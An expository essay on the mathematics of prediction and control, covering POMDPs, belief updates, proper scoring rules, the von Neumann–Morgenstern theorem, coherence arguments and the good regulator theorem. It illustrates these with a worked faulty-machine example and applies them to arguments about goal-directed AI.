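# Intelligence as prediction and control: the formal frameworks and what they imply for goal-directed agents

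## Agents, beliefs and decisions: the concepts the frameworks share

Control theory, economics, theoretical neuroscience and reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by numerical rewards) have each described intelligent systems in terms of prediction and control. Prediction means assigning probabilities to what the system will observe. Control, or steering, means choosing actions that make some outcomes more likely than others. An agent is a system that does both, and its environment is everything it observes and acts on. The frameworks differ on how closely prediction and control depend on each other, and on which part of the mathematics represents an agent's goals. But they share most of their basic vocabulary, and a small maintenance problem about a machine that may be faulty can illustrate nearly all of it.

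### Defining intelligence by its work

Defining intelligence by what it does, without specifying its parts, goes back to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study any object through its inputs and outputs alone. They equated purposeful behaviour with negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from a goal corrects the next movement. They singled out behaviour that also extrapolates, as when a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to a failed wartime project to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, summed up the approach in the question "what does it do?" and called the field the art of "steermanship".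 Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and treated it as an effect that many different sets of capacities could produce. The same idea opens *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel both turn other forms of energy into motion, though they have very little in common inside, and hold that intelligence is likewise whatever does the work of predicting and steering.

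Predictive ability alone is a poor definition of intelligence. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) describes two people who both foresee rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. Judged by predictive accuracy, they are equally intelligent, and a weather-forecasting system is intelligent too. Chen therefore adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) classes acting on predictions as agency only, and requires intelligence to include learning from interaction and monitoring whether the predictions still work. The disagreement is partly about what the word "intelligence" should mean, and both definitions require a predictor connected to something that chooses actions.

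### The loop and its formal versions

The agent receives an observation, revises its belief about the situation, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, which produces the next observation. In Legg and Hutter's version, the environment also sends a reward at each step, a number for how good the agent's current situation is. They chose rewards because they let a tester set a goal without language, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick.

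Agents built on language models fit the loop. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the observation is the current web page and the shopping instruction. The action is a line of text, such as a search query or a click on the "buy now" button, and the environment returns the next page and a reward. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) formalises the task this way, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, applies the same formalism to the whole field.

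That formalism is older than language models. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In an MDP the agent always sees the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, begin with a robot that can't always do so. It moves around an office building, but its wheels sometimes overshoot and it sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. They model such problems as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which hides the state from the agent and adds a set of observations and a rule that gives the probability of each one.

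Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, has a compact notation for all this. At step $t$ the hidden state is $z_t$, the observation $x_t$ and the action $a_t$. The history $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done up to its $t$-th observation. A policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ is a rule, possibly random, that gives the next action from the history so far. The agent's world model is a pair $(p, T)$: $p$ supplies the starting probabilities $p(z_1)$ and the observation rule $p(x \mid z)$, while $T(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$ is the agent's account of how its actions change the world. Once someone fixes a policy, the world model gives a probability to every complete run of $N$ steps, $\tau = (z_1, x_1, a_1, \ldots, z_N, x_N, a_N)$:

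$$Q_\pi(\tau) = p(z_1)\,p(x_1 \mid z_1)\,\pi(a_1 \mid h_1)\prod_{t=2}^{N} T(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,p(x_t \mid z_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The factors follow the order of events (new state, observation, action), and their product describes the future the agent expects from its policy. The actual future may differ, because the definition doesn't require $(p, T)$ to match the world. Levine's example is a delivery drone with a harmless goal that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map wrongly marks a highway as the customer's address.

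The goal enters separately, as a utility function $u(\tau)$ that assigns each run a number. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected value of $u$ under $Q_\pi$. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states conditions on preferences under which such a function exists. Summed reward is a special case in which $u(\tau)$ adds up one number per step. Reward is a signal the agent receives during a run, whereas a utility function ranks whole runs and can depend on features of the hidden state that no signal reveals. Active inference, a rival tradition, instead represents the goal as a probability distribution and minimises a quantity called free energy.

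### Keeping a belief

An agent that cannot see the state can still keep a probability for each possible state. This distribution, $q_t$, is its belief state. Updating it takes two steps. Before the new observation arrives, the agent pushes its old belief through the transition rule:

$$\bar q_t(z) = \sum_{z'} T(z \mid z', a_{t-1})\, q_{t-1}(z')$$

When $x_t$ arrives, the agent multiplies each state's probability by how strongly that state predicted the observation, then rescales so that the total is 1. That is Bayes's rule:

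$$q_t(z) = \frac{p(x_t \mid z)\,\bar q_t(z)}{\sum_{z'} p(x_t \mid z')\,\bar q_t(z')}$$

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example in a corridor of four squares, with the goal at the third. The other three squares look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way; an agent that moves into a wall stays put. The agent begins with probability 1/3 on each non-goal square, moves east, and does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for squares one, two and four. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, square four has probability 0.736, since an agent on square two would very likely have reached the goal. The agent has nearly located itself by combining its moves with two observations, neither of which could distinguish among the non-goal squares on its own.

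A correctly computed belief state is also a sufficient statistic, which means that given the belief, the rest of the history adds no information about the current state, so the agent can discard it. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore split the agent into a state estimator, which maintains the belief, and a policy, which maps beliefs to actions.

Exact updating takes a lot of computation when there are many states, because the denominator in Bayes's rule is a sum over all of them. For an agent that reads and writes free text, it is not clear what the list of states would be. Many language-model agents reread their whole history at every step. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two copies of a small language model, one as the estimator and one as the policy. The estimator keeps a list of short claims about the environment, each labelled on a scale from "confirmed"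 to "unknown". The policy model receives only the goal, this list and the latest observation. Across three kinds of text game, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the pair completed 72.8% of tasks, against 58.3% for the same model trained to output actions directly. With a 4-billion-parameter model the margin fell to 79.3% against 74.0%, and in the cooking games the model trained to output actions directly did better, 75.5% to 69.0%. An explicit belief seems to help weak models, but it is not essential.

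### Planning from the end

Beliefs alone do not determine what an agent should do. When the number of steps is fixed, the standard method for choosing actions is backward induction, which starts with the last decision. Nothing comes after that decision, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate expected reward. The planner finds this action for every situation the agent might be in at that point and records its value. It then moves one step earlier, where an action's value is its immediate expected reward plus the average of the recorded values of the situations it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The planner again picks the best action for each situation, records its value, and repeats until it reaches the first step.

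The result is a policy that gives an action for each situation, whereas a fixed list of moves would fail as soon as something unexpected happened. If the process has no last step, the usual solution is to multiply each reward by a discount factor below 1 for every step of delay. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to assuming the run has a constant chance of ending at each step. With discounting, the same backward sweep approaches the best policy if it continues for long enough.

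In a POMDP the "situations" are belief states, so an action that only gathers information has value when it makes better decisions possible later. The planner therefore needs no separate rule for seeking information.

### The faulty machine

A machine is faulty with probability 0.2. Running it while it is faulty costs 10, and running a sound machine costs nothing. Repairing it costs 3 and always works. Inspecting it costs 1 and reveals its state, after which the operator repairs a faulty machine and runs a sound one. There is also an alarm, which sounds with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.1 if it is not. Utility here is minus the total cost. (Kaelbling and colleagues let the observation depend on the action as well as the state, which covers inspection directly. In Levine's notation the hidden state would also have to record whether an inspection has just taken place.)

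The best action can be found by working backwards from the choice that follows an inspection. At that point, the operator should repair a faulty machine, since a repair costs 3 and running it costs 10, and run a sound one, which costs nothing. If $p$ is the current probability of a fault, inspecting therefore has an expected cost of $1 + 3p$. Running has an expected cost of $10p$, and repairing costs 3 whatever $p$ is. Before any reading, $p = 0.2$, so the expected costs are 2 for running, 3 for repairing and 1.6 for inspecting, and the operator should inspect. Treating the most probable state, "sound", as certain would lead the operator to run the machine instead, at an expected cost 0.4 higher.

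The probability that the machine is faulty and the alarm sounds is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, and the probability that the machine works and the alarm sounds is $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a fault therefore rises from $0.2$ to $0.18 / 0.26 = 0.692$. If it stays silent, the probability falls to $0.02 / 0.74 = 0.027$.

| What the operator knows | Probability of a fault | Run | Repair | Inspect | Best action |
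|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reading yet | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 1.6 | Inspect |
| Alarm sounds | 0.692 | 6.92 | 3 | 3.08 | Repair |
| Alarm is silent | 0.027 | 0.27 | 3 | 1.08 | Run |

After an alarm, inspecting is slightly worse than repairing immediately, because the inspection would cost 1 and probably just confirm that a repair is needed. An operator who always knows whether the alarm has sounded before choosing expects to pay $0.26 \times 3 + 0.74 \times 0.27$, or about 0.98, compared with 1.6 for the best choice without the alarm. The alarm is therefore worth 0.62 per decision, entirely because it informs the operator's choice.

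The best action changes where the two lowest cost lines cross. Running and inspecting cost the same when $10p = 1 + 3p$, at $p = 1/7$ (about 0.143). Inspecting and repairing cost the same when $1 + 3p = 3$, at $p = 2/3$. The operator should therefore run the machine below 1/7, inspect it between 1/7 and 2/3, and repair it above 2/3. Running and repairing also cost the same at 0.3, but inspecting costs less there. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik (1973) proved that with finitely many decisions left, the best achievable payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the state probabilities. Their paper also includes a machine-maintenance problem. In the example here, the lowest cost plotted against $p$ consists of three straight segments that meet at 1/7 and 2/3.

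The alarm also gives a way to measure how bad a belief is. Call $-\log s(z)$ the surprise of an observer who gave probability $s(z)$ to what turned out to be the case. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra surprise from using a distribution $s$ when $r$ is the true one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, s) = \sum_z r(z)\log\frac{r(z)}{s(z)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If an operator misses the alarm and still puts the probability of a fault at 0.2 when the right figure is 0.692, the divergence is 0.57 using natural logarithms. Swapping the distributions gives 0.52, so KL divergence depends on their order and is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Levine notes that training a language model to predict text means reducing the KL divergence between human writing and the model's distribution over texts.

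The example also shows the difference between wrong beliefs and wrong costs. Suppose the alarm actually goes off for half of all sound machines, but the operator's world model still puts that rate at 0.1. After an alarm, the true probability of a fault is then only 0.31, and the operator pays 3 for a repair when inspecting would have cost 1.93 on average. A tally of alarms against faults would eventually expose this error in the operator's beliefs. Now suppose the alarm figures are correct, but a breakdown actually costs the owner 20 and whoever set up the system entered 10. The probabilities don't change, but the lower switch point should be 1/17. At a fault probability of 0.1, the system runs a machine at a true expected cost of 2 when inspecting it would have cost 1.3 on average. A tally of alarms and faults would never reveal this mistake.

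## Scoring predictions and ranking outcomes: the argument that these are two kinds of work

The machine operator's records could show that a belief about the alarm was wrong, but never that a cost was wrong. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a similar distinction holds for intelligence in general. A forecast can be checked against something outside the forecaster. If the sky turns out to be blue, whoever gave blue a higher probability did better. Since there is only one sky to check against, forecasters who begin with the same information should come to agree as they improve. Any program that becomes good at predicting the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky will predict blue, grey or black, not plaid, however its designers built it.

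Steering, unlike prediction, has no common endpoint. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled. If Alice hates pineapple pizza and Bob likes it, getting one is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob, so an observer can't judge their competence without knowing what each wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter. They think that, for AI developers, more data and computing power tend to correct mistaken predictions, but nothing comparable corrects a mistaken aim. The reason they give is that no simple score that resists gaming measures how far a system is steering where its designers want. They don't claim that real systems keep prediction and steering in separate modules, and they hold that strong prediction itself requires some steering.

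Two pieces of mathematics stand behind the argument, one about scoring forecasts and one about ranking outcomes.

### Scoring a forecast

The obvious ways of scoring forecasts reward dishonesty. If a developer rewards an AI in proportion to the number it attaches to the right answer, it will learn to attach an enormous number to every answer. If the developer then requires the numbers to add up to 100%, it will learn to put the whole 100% on the likeliest answer. Take an event with an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who reports 100% earns 1 on eight occasions out of ten, or 0.8 on average. A forecaster who honestly reports 80% for the event and 20% against it earns

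$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

(Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the 0.04 from the occasions when the event doesn't happen.) In general, a report of $q$ scores $0.2 + 0.6q$ on average, so exaggerating raises the average score all the way up to a report of certainty.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly, in 1950. The Brier score penalises the forecaster by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

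The logarithmic score uses surprise as the penalty. For the 80% event, a report of $q$ brings an average surprise of

$$-0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q).$$

The slope of this expression is $-0.8/q + 0.2/(1-q)$, which is negative below $q = 0.8$, zero at 0.8 and positive above it. The honest report, 0.8, is therefore the only one that minimizes the average surprise. The same is true for any other probability, because the average surprise exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence between the true distribution and the reported one, which is zero only when they agree.

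| Reported probability of an 80% event | Stated probability (higher is better) | Brier penalty (lower is better) | Average surprise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.545 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | infinite |

Infinitely many strictly proper rules reward honesty, including the Brier score, which also has its best value at 0.8. To single out the logarithm, Yudkowsky and Soares add the requirement that the score not depend on how a question is divided up. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.8 to a blue sky and, if the sky is blue, 0.9 to dry ground. The probability of "blue and dry" is then 0.72. If it is blue and dry, the surprise on the two separate questions is $0.223 + 0.105$, which equals the surprise on the combined question, $-\ln 0.72 = 0.329$, apart from rounding. The Brier score does not meet this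 requirement. If the forecaster also gives dry ground 0.9 when the sky is grey, the Brier penalty for the same outcome, summed over every possible answer, is 0.10 for the two separate questions and about 0.118 for the combined question.

This requirement leads to the logarithm in a few steps. We can split a question with three answers, A, B and C, into "A or not?" followed, if necessary, by "B or C?". If the answer is A, the second question never arises, so the score can depend only on the probability the forecaster gave to A, a property statisticians call locality. If the answer is B, the score for B must equal the score for "not A" plus the score for "B, given not A". The probability of B is the product of the probabilities of those two answers, so the score must turn multiplication into addition, and the only continuous functions that do this are multiples of the logarithm. The statistical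 literature usually starts from locality. As Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry note in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011), the logarithmic score is the only proper rule that is local in this strict sense, provided there are more than two possible outcomes. With only two, every rule is trivially local because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other.

Strictly proper scoring rules can disagree about which of two forecasters is better when neither is perfect. In that case, Yudkowsky and Soares go too far in concluding that there is, roughly speaking, "only one really good way" to evaluate predictions. In the table, the Brier score ranks a forecaster who says 1 above a forecaster who says 0.5, and the logarithmic score ranks them the other way round. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, gives an example with two bell curves, one too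 wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. The logarithmic score ranks the wide forecast higher, the continuous ranked probability score (a standard rule in meteorology) ranks the narrow one higher, and a third strictly proper rule rates them equal. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements persist even with infinite data, and recommend choosing the rule to suit the application.

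Du still thinks the logarithmic score should always be among the rules one reports. Under the continuous ranked probability score, a forecast with two separate peaks gets its best possible score if the outcome lands midway between them, where the forecaster assigned no probability. However, *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) records an old complaint that the logarithmic score is unbounded and too sensitive to small changes in a forecast. A single wrong prediction made with certainty outweighs any number of good ones. The choice among strictly proper rules is thus partly a judgement about which errors matter. But if one forecaster reports the true probabilities, all of these rules rank that forecaster first in expectation.

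### From preferences to a utility function

For steering, the central result is the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns an agent that compares lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. Write $L \succeq M$ if the agent likes $L$ at least as much as $M$. There are four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, $L \succeq M$ or $M \succeq L$, or both.
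- **Transitivity:** if $L \succeq M$ and $M \succeq N$, then $L \succeq N$.
- **Continuity:** if the agent strictly prefers $L$ to $M$ and $M$ to $N$, then some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is better than $M$ and some other mixture of them is worse.
- **Independence:** mixing $L$ and $M$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

If all four hold, there is a utility function $u$ such that

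$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

Levine notes that $u$ is unique except that we can multiply it by a positive number and add a constant, as we do when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

The proof constructs $u$ from the agent's preferences over gambles. Let $b$ be the best outcome and $w$ the worst. For any outcome $\omega$, the agent compares getting $\omega$ for certain with a gamble that yields $b$ with probability $p$ and $w$ otherwise. At $p = 1$ the gamble is at least as good as $\omega$, and at $p = 0$ it is no better. By completeness, the agent can compare the two at every value of $p$ in between. By independence, raising $p$ always improves the gamble. By continuity, the agent's preference cannot switch from $\omega$ to the gamble without passing through a probability at which the agent is indifferent. That probability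 is $u(\omega)$.

Next, we replace each outcome in a lottery $L$ with its matching gamble. By independence, the agent likes the result exactly as much as $L$. The result is a single gamble between $b$ and $w$, in which the probability of $b$ is $\sum_\omega L(\omega)u(\omega)$. The agent prefers whichever gamble gives the higher chance of $b$, so by transitivity it prefers the original lottery for which this sum is larger.

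In the machine example, the best outcome is that nothing goes wrong and the worst is a breakdown. If a breakdown costs 10 and the owner cares only about average cost, the repair bill of 3 has a utility of 0.7, since a 0.3 chance of losing 10 is equally bad. For an owner who would lose 20 in a breakdown, the same bill has a utility of 0.85. Both owners satisfy every axiom, and so would a saboteur who ranks the breakdown first, so the axioms leave the agent's goal as a free parameter.

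The theorem is less help with beliefs, because it assumes the agent already knows the probabilities in each lottery. Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as showing that an efficient agent has both probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, but that description is closer to Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem. Savage derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices between acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Roughly, if an agent would rather bet on a machine being faulty than on it being sound, for the same prize, it considers a fault more likely. This works only if the prize is worth the same in either state. A spare part would be a poor prize, because it is worth more when the machine is broken.

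Yudkowsky and Soares use Aesop's fox to illustrate what happens when beliefs and preferences mix. The fox jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides that they were probably sour. Suppose a rabbit later offers to fetch the grapes for a small fee and the fox refuses. If he wanted them, he has passed up a bargain, and if he didn't, he wasted his energy jumping. He would have done better to keep his estimate of the grapes' sweetness separate from his ability to reach them.

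### Money pumps and the completeness axiom

The theorem describes agents that satisfy its axioms, but gives no reason to expect that any agent will. The usual reason given is that agents that violate the axioms can be exploited. *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (Bales, 2025) considers an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It ends up with the apple it started with, three pence poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. According to this argument, an AI that anyone could exploit in this way would not be very capable, so capable AIs will satisfy the axioms and act as expected-utility maximisers.

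In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) found that none of the results that writers on AI safety cite for this conclusion establishes it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention losses. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem shows that avoiding policies that another policy matches or beats in every circumstance, and beats in at least one, amounts to maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Some of these results count as coherence theorems if the term covers any result on which avoiding a certain kind of loss requires a certain kind of consistency, but the full conclusion still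 doesn't follow from them.

Thornley mainly challenges completeness, the assumption that an agent with no preference between two things must be indifferent between them. The agent may instead be unable to compare them, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes the two cases. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

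Gaps can also expose an agent to a money pump. Let A be the egg with the dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. An agent with no preference between B and either of the others may swap A for B and then B for A−, losing a dollar. But its preferences don't require these swaps. To prevent the loss, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option that is strictly worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, the agent then refuses A− and keeps the album. Thornley proves that an agent can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. The best-developed money pumps for the other three axioms, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps.

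It seems that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still be impossible to exploit, but it has to remember what it has turned down. Once it has given up A for B, it treats B as better than A− (a slightly worse version of A), although it had no such preference before. Over a single run of trades, its choices may be hard to distinguish from those of an agent with complete preferences. But under Thornley's policy, there is no guarantee that one utility function, fixed in advance, fits the agent's choices in every run.

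Bales adds that ordinary money pumps don't work against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and still pay a penny when the risk is one in a trillion. That may be foolish, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid exploitation altogether. A weakness does harm only if somebody knows about it and can use it, and removing every weakness takes effort that could go into something more useful. Company boards, for example, face fierce competition yet decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

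Bales still accepts that the pressure to make systems competent tends to push them towards expected-utility maximisation, mostly in situations they often meet and where others might take advantage of them. This tendency is enough to support Yudkowsky and Soares's weaker claim that a mind which does a hard task very effectively is doing both belief-like and preference-like work, if only implicitly. But we can't predict the behaviour of a particular system from this tendency alone.

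### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects from a different direction: even if an agent does maximise expected utility, that may say nothing about what it will do. Take any policy whatever, and define a utility function that gives 1 for an action $a$ after a history $h$ if the policy would take that action, and 0 otherwise:

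$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The policy collects the maximum at every step, so it maximises $U$ perfectly. A robot that just twitches is an expected-utility maximiser in this sense. So is the fruit trader, if it values a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. Shah argues that the fears about expected-utility maximisers are about systems that pursue goals in the ordinary sense, and the theorems don't show that an intelligent system must be one.

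The construction is sound, but its importance is disputed. Katja Grace replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) that coherence depends on the preferences an agent actually has, not on those an observer could invent to explain its behaviour. An airline that takes a traveller's money and returns them to where they started has money-pumped them if they wanted only to save money, but not if they wanted the trip. In the first case, it is a money pump even though some utility function over travel histories would fit the traveller's behaviour perfectly. An agent that cares about money or fruit has a reason to stop when it notices that it is going round in circles.

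Another reply is based on how AI agents are trained. Levine observes that developers now train most of them by reinforcement learning. If the reward depends on results, such as whether a program runs or a customer gets the right product, an agent that pays to end up back where it started will score badly, and training will tend to remove that behavior. This may well be the better argument for expecting goal-directed AI, but it depends on how developers choose to train their systems, which no theorem determines. It also doesn't show that the trained agent's own goal will be the reward.

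Shah's construction weakens one part of the case for two kinds of work, because it means that the claim "this mind has beliefs and a utility function" has no content until one restricts what the utility function may rank, for instance to amounts of money or states of a machine. (Whether an observer can work out which utility function a system really has is a separate problem.) It strengthens another part, because if the possible utility functions include one for every conceivable behaviour, goals can vary even more freely than the examples of generals and pizzas suggest.

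### How far predictions converge

The other half of the argument is that good predictors converge if they have "the same starting information". Real agents will differ in their priors, data and computing power, and some of these differences are more serious than others.

Differences in priors often shrink as evidence accumulates. Suppose one observer of the machine starts with a fault probability of 0.2 and another with 0.01. One alarm raises these to 0.692 and 0.083, which are still far apart. If the alarm goes off on three separate tests, and the tests are independent given the machine's state, the probabilities become 0.995 and 0.880. After five alarms they are 0.9999 and 0.998.

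Suppose an observer has a prior over several hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every sequence of observations, and gives the true hypothesis a weight $w$. The probability that the observer assigns to the whole sequence is then at least $w$ times the probability that the true hypothesis assigns to it. Taking logarithms shows that the observer's total surprise exceeds that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most $-\ln w$. If $w$ is one in a thousand, this bound is about 6.9, however many observations there are. The average excess per observation therefore shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate, and two observers who both gave the truth some weight will end up making nearly the same forecasts most of the time.

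This fails completely if $w = 0$, as it is for an observer who never considered the true hypothesis. It also covers only observations that arrive. If two theories agree about everything that has happened so far but disagree about what will happen when somebody tries something new, no scoring rule can separate them until somebody tries it. This matters for AI because the predictions people most want to check are often about situations nobody has been in. The argument also assumes that the forecast doesn't alter the outcome.

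Disagreements that come from different data are harder to resolve. If one person heard the alarm and another didn't, they can both reason perfectly and arrive at probabilities of 0.692 and 0.2, respectively. They will go on disagreeing until they talk to each other or see the machine fail. An agent's data also depend partly on its actions. An operator who repairs the machine after every alarm, without opening it first, never finds out how many of the alarms were false. An operator with a different repair bill would inspect more often and so learn the alarm's true error rate. Different goals can therefore lead to lasting differences in belief, which a simple division between prediction and steering leaves out.

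Two agents with the same information can give different probabilities if one has more computing power. For example, the last digit of the smallest prime factor of a very large number follows from the number alone, but an agent that can factor the number will give different probabilities for that digit than one that can't. Giving the weaker agent more computing power should remove the disagreement. But if its computing power is permanently limited, even the choice of scoring rule can have a lasting effect on its predictions. A crude forecaster that can only give the 80% event a probability of 0.5 or 1 will settle on 1 if its designer trains it with the Brier score and on 0.5 with the logarithmic score, and more data won't remove this difference.

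So agents' predictions tend to converge most when the agents share plenty of data, have enough computing power to use it, and face questions that observation will settle. Goals still differ from predictions, because each failure of predictions to converge has a known kind of remedy, whether a wider prior, more data or a faster computer. None of these would lead the owner who loses 10 in a breakdown and the owner who loses 20 to adopt the same repair policy, and neither owner is making a mistake. The same applies to a system that learns what people want. How much a breakdown costs the owner is a fact, and a good predictor may forecast it accurately while still choosing its actions using the figure of 10 that somebody typed in.

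## The good regulator theorem: must a controller model what it controls?

The alarm helped the operator of the faulty machine by improving a belief that the operator then acted on. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have proved something more general, that nothing can control a system well without modelling it, but their proof establishes a much weaker result. They wrote that designers had treated model-making as optional, and that the theorem made it compulsory and applied to the brain as much as to air traffic control. Their paper has more than 1,700 citations. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists work in psychology, neuroscience and robotics that still cites it as proof that a successful agent needs an internal model.

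### What the theorem shows

A system is in some random state, such as the weather outside a building. A regulator sees that state exactly and chooses a response, and the state and the response together determine an outcome $Z$. Conant and Ashby call the regulator successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

Entropy is the average surprise of an observer who knows how often each outcome occurs. It is zero when the outcome is always the same. Here is a small case with three kinds of weather and four responses:

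| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool | Furnace on full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | too cold | too cold | too hot |
| Mild | too hot | comfortable | too cold | too hot |
| Hot | too hot | too hot | comfortable | too hot |

Suppose the three kinds of weather are equally likely. A regulator heats when it is cold and cools when it is hot, but in mild weather it tosses a coin between doing nothing and cooling. The building is then comfortable five times out of six and too cold the rest of the time, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.45 (using natural logarithms). Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, so the regulator should always do nothing in mild weather, which reduces the entropy to zero.

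The same argument rules out any regulator that, in a single state of the system, mixes responses with different outcomes. An optimal regulator may still mix responses that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. Without such mixing, each state of the system gets exactly one response, so the simplest optimal regulator has a deterministic policy. The theorem establishes only this, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are a function of the system's state.

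The last column of the table shows how little this means. A regulator that leaves the furnace on full in all weathers gets the same outcome every time, so the outcome's entropy is zero. Its policy is also deterministic, since a constant is a function of the weather. The theorem therefore counts it as a good regulator and a model of the weather, although it carries no information about the weather. Entropy measures how consistent the outcome is, regardless of whether anyone wants that outcome. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gives a similar example, a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F.

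Conant and Ashby acknowledged that they were defining success as low entropy and that some optimal regulators are not models. The more serious gap is that their regulator already observes the state of the system, so it has nothing to predict.

### When limited memory forces a model

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, repairs the result in two stages. In the first, the regulator receives only evidence about the state, such as an alarm, and maximises expected utility. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same probabilities for the state, any given response has the same expected utility under both, so responding differently brings no benefit. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it had calculated those probabilities and chosen its response from them alone. A lookup table from alarm readings to responses would behave the same way. Harwood, in *A Generalization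 of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extends this stage to regulators that minimise entropy, a case Wentworth had left open, and stresses that such results describe behaviour, not internal structure.

The second stage does constrain what is inside the regulator. Suppose a night operator takes several readings from the machine's alarm and leaves a note for the day operator. In the morning, the day operator learns the price of a repair and must choose between repairing the machine and running it, which costs 10 if it is faulty. If a repair always costs 3, the night operator can work out the better choice, and the note need only be "repair" or "run". But if the price could be anything from 0 to 10, the note has to convey the probability of a fault. Take two nights that end with fault probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. At a price of 4.5, the day operator should run the machine after the first night and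 repair it after the second, so if the note were the same on both nights, the day operator would sometimes choose wrongly.

The note doesn't need to contain anything else. If the readings are independent given the machine's state, an alarm followed by a silence returns the probability to its starting value of 0.2, so the note for that night can be the same as the note for a night when nobody took a reading.

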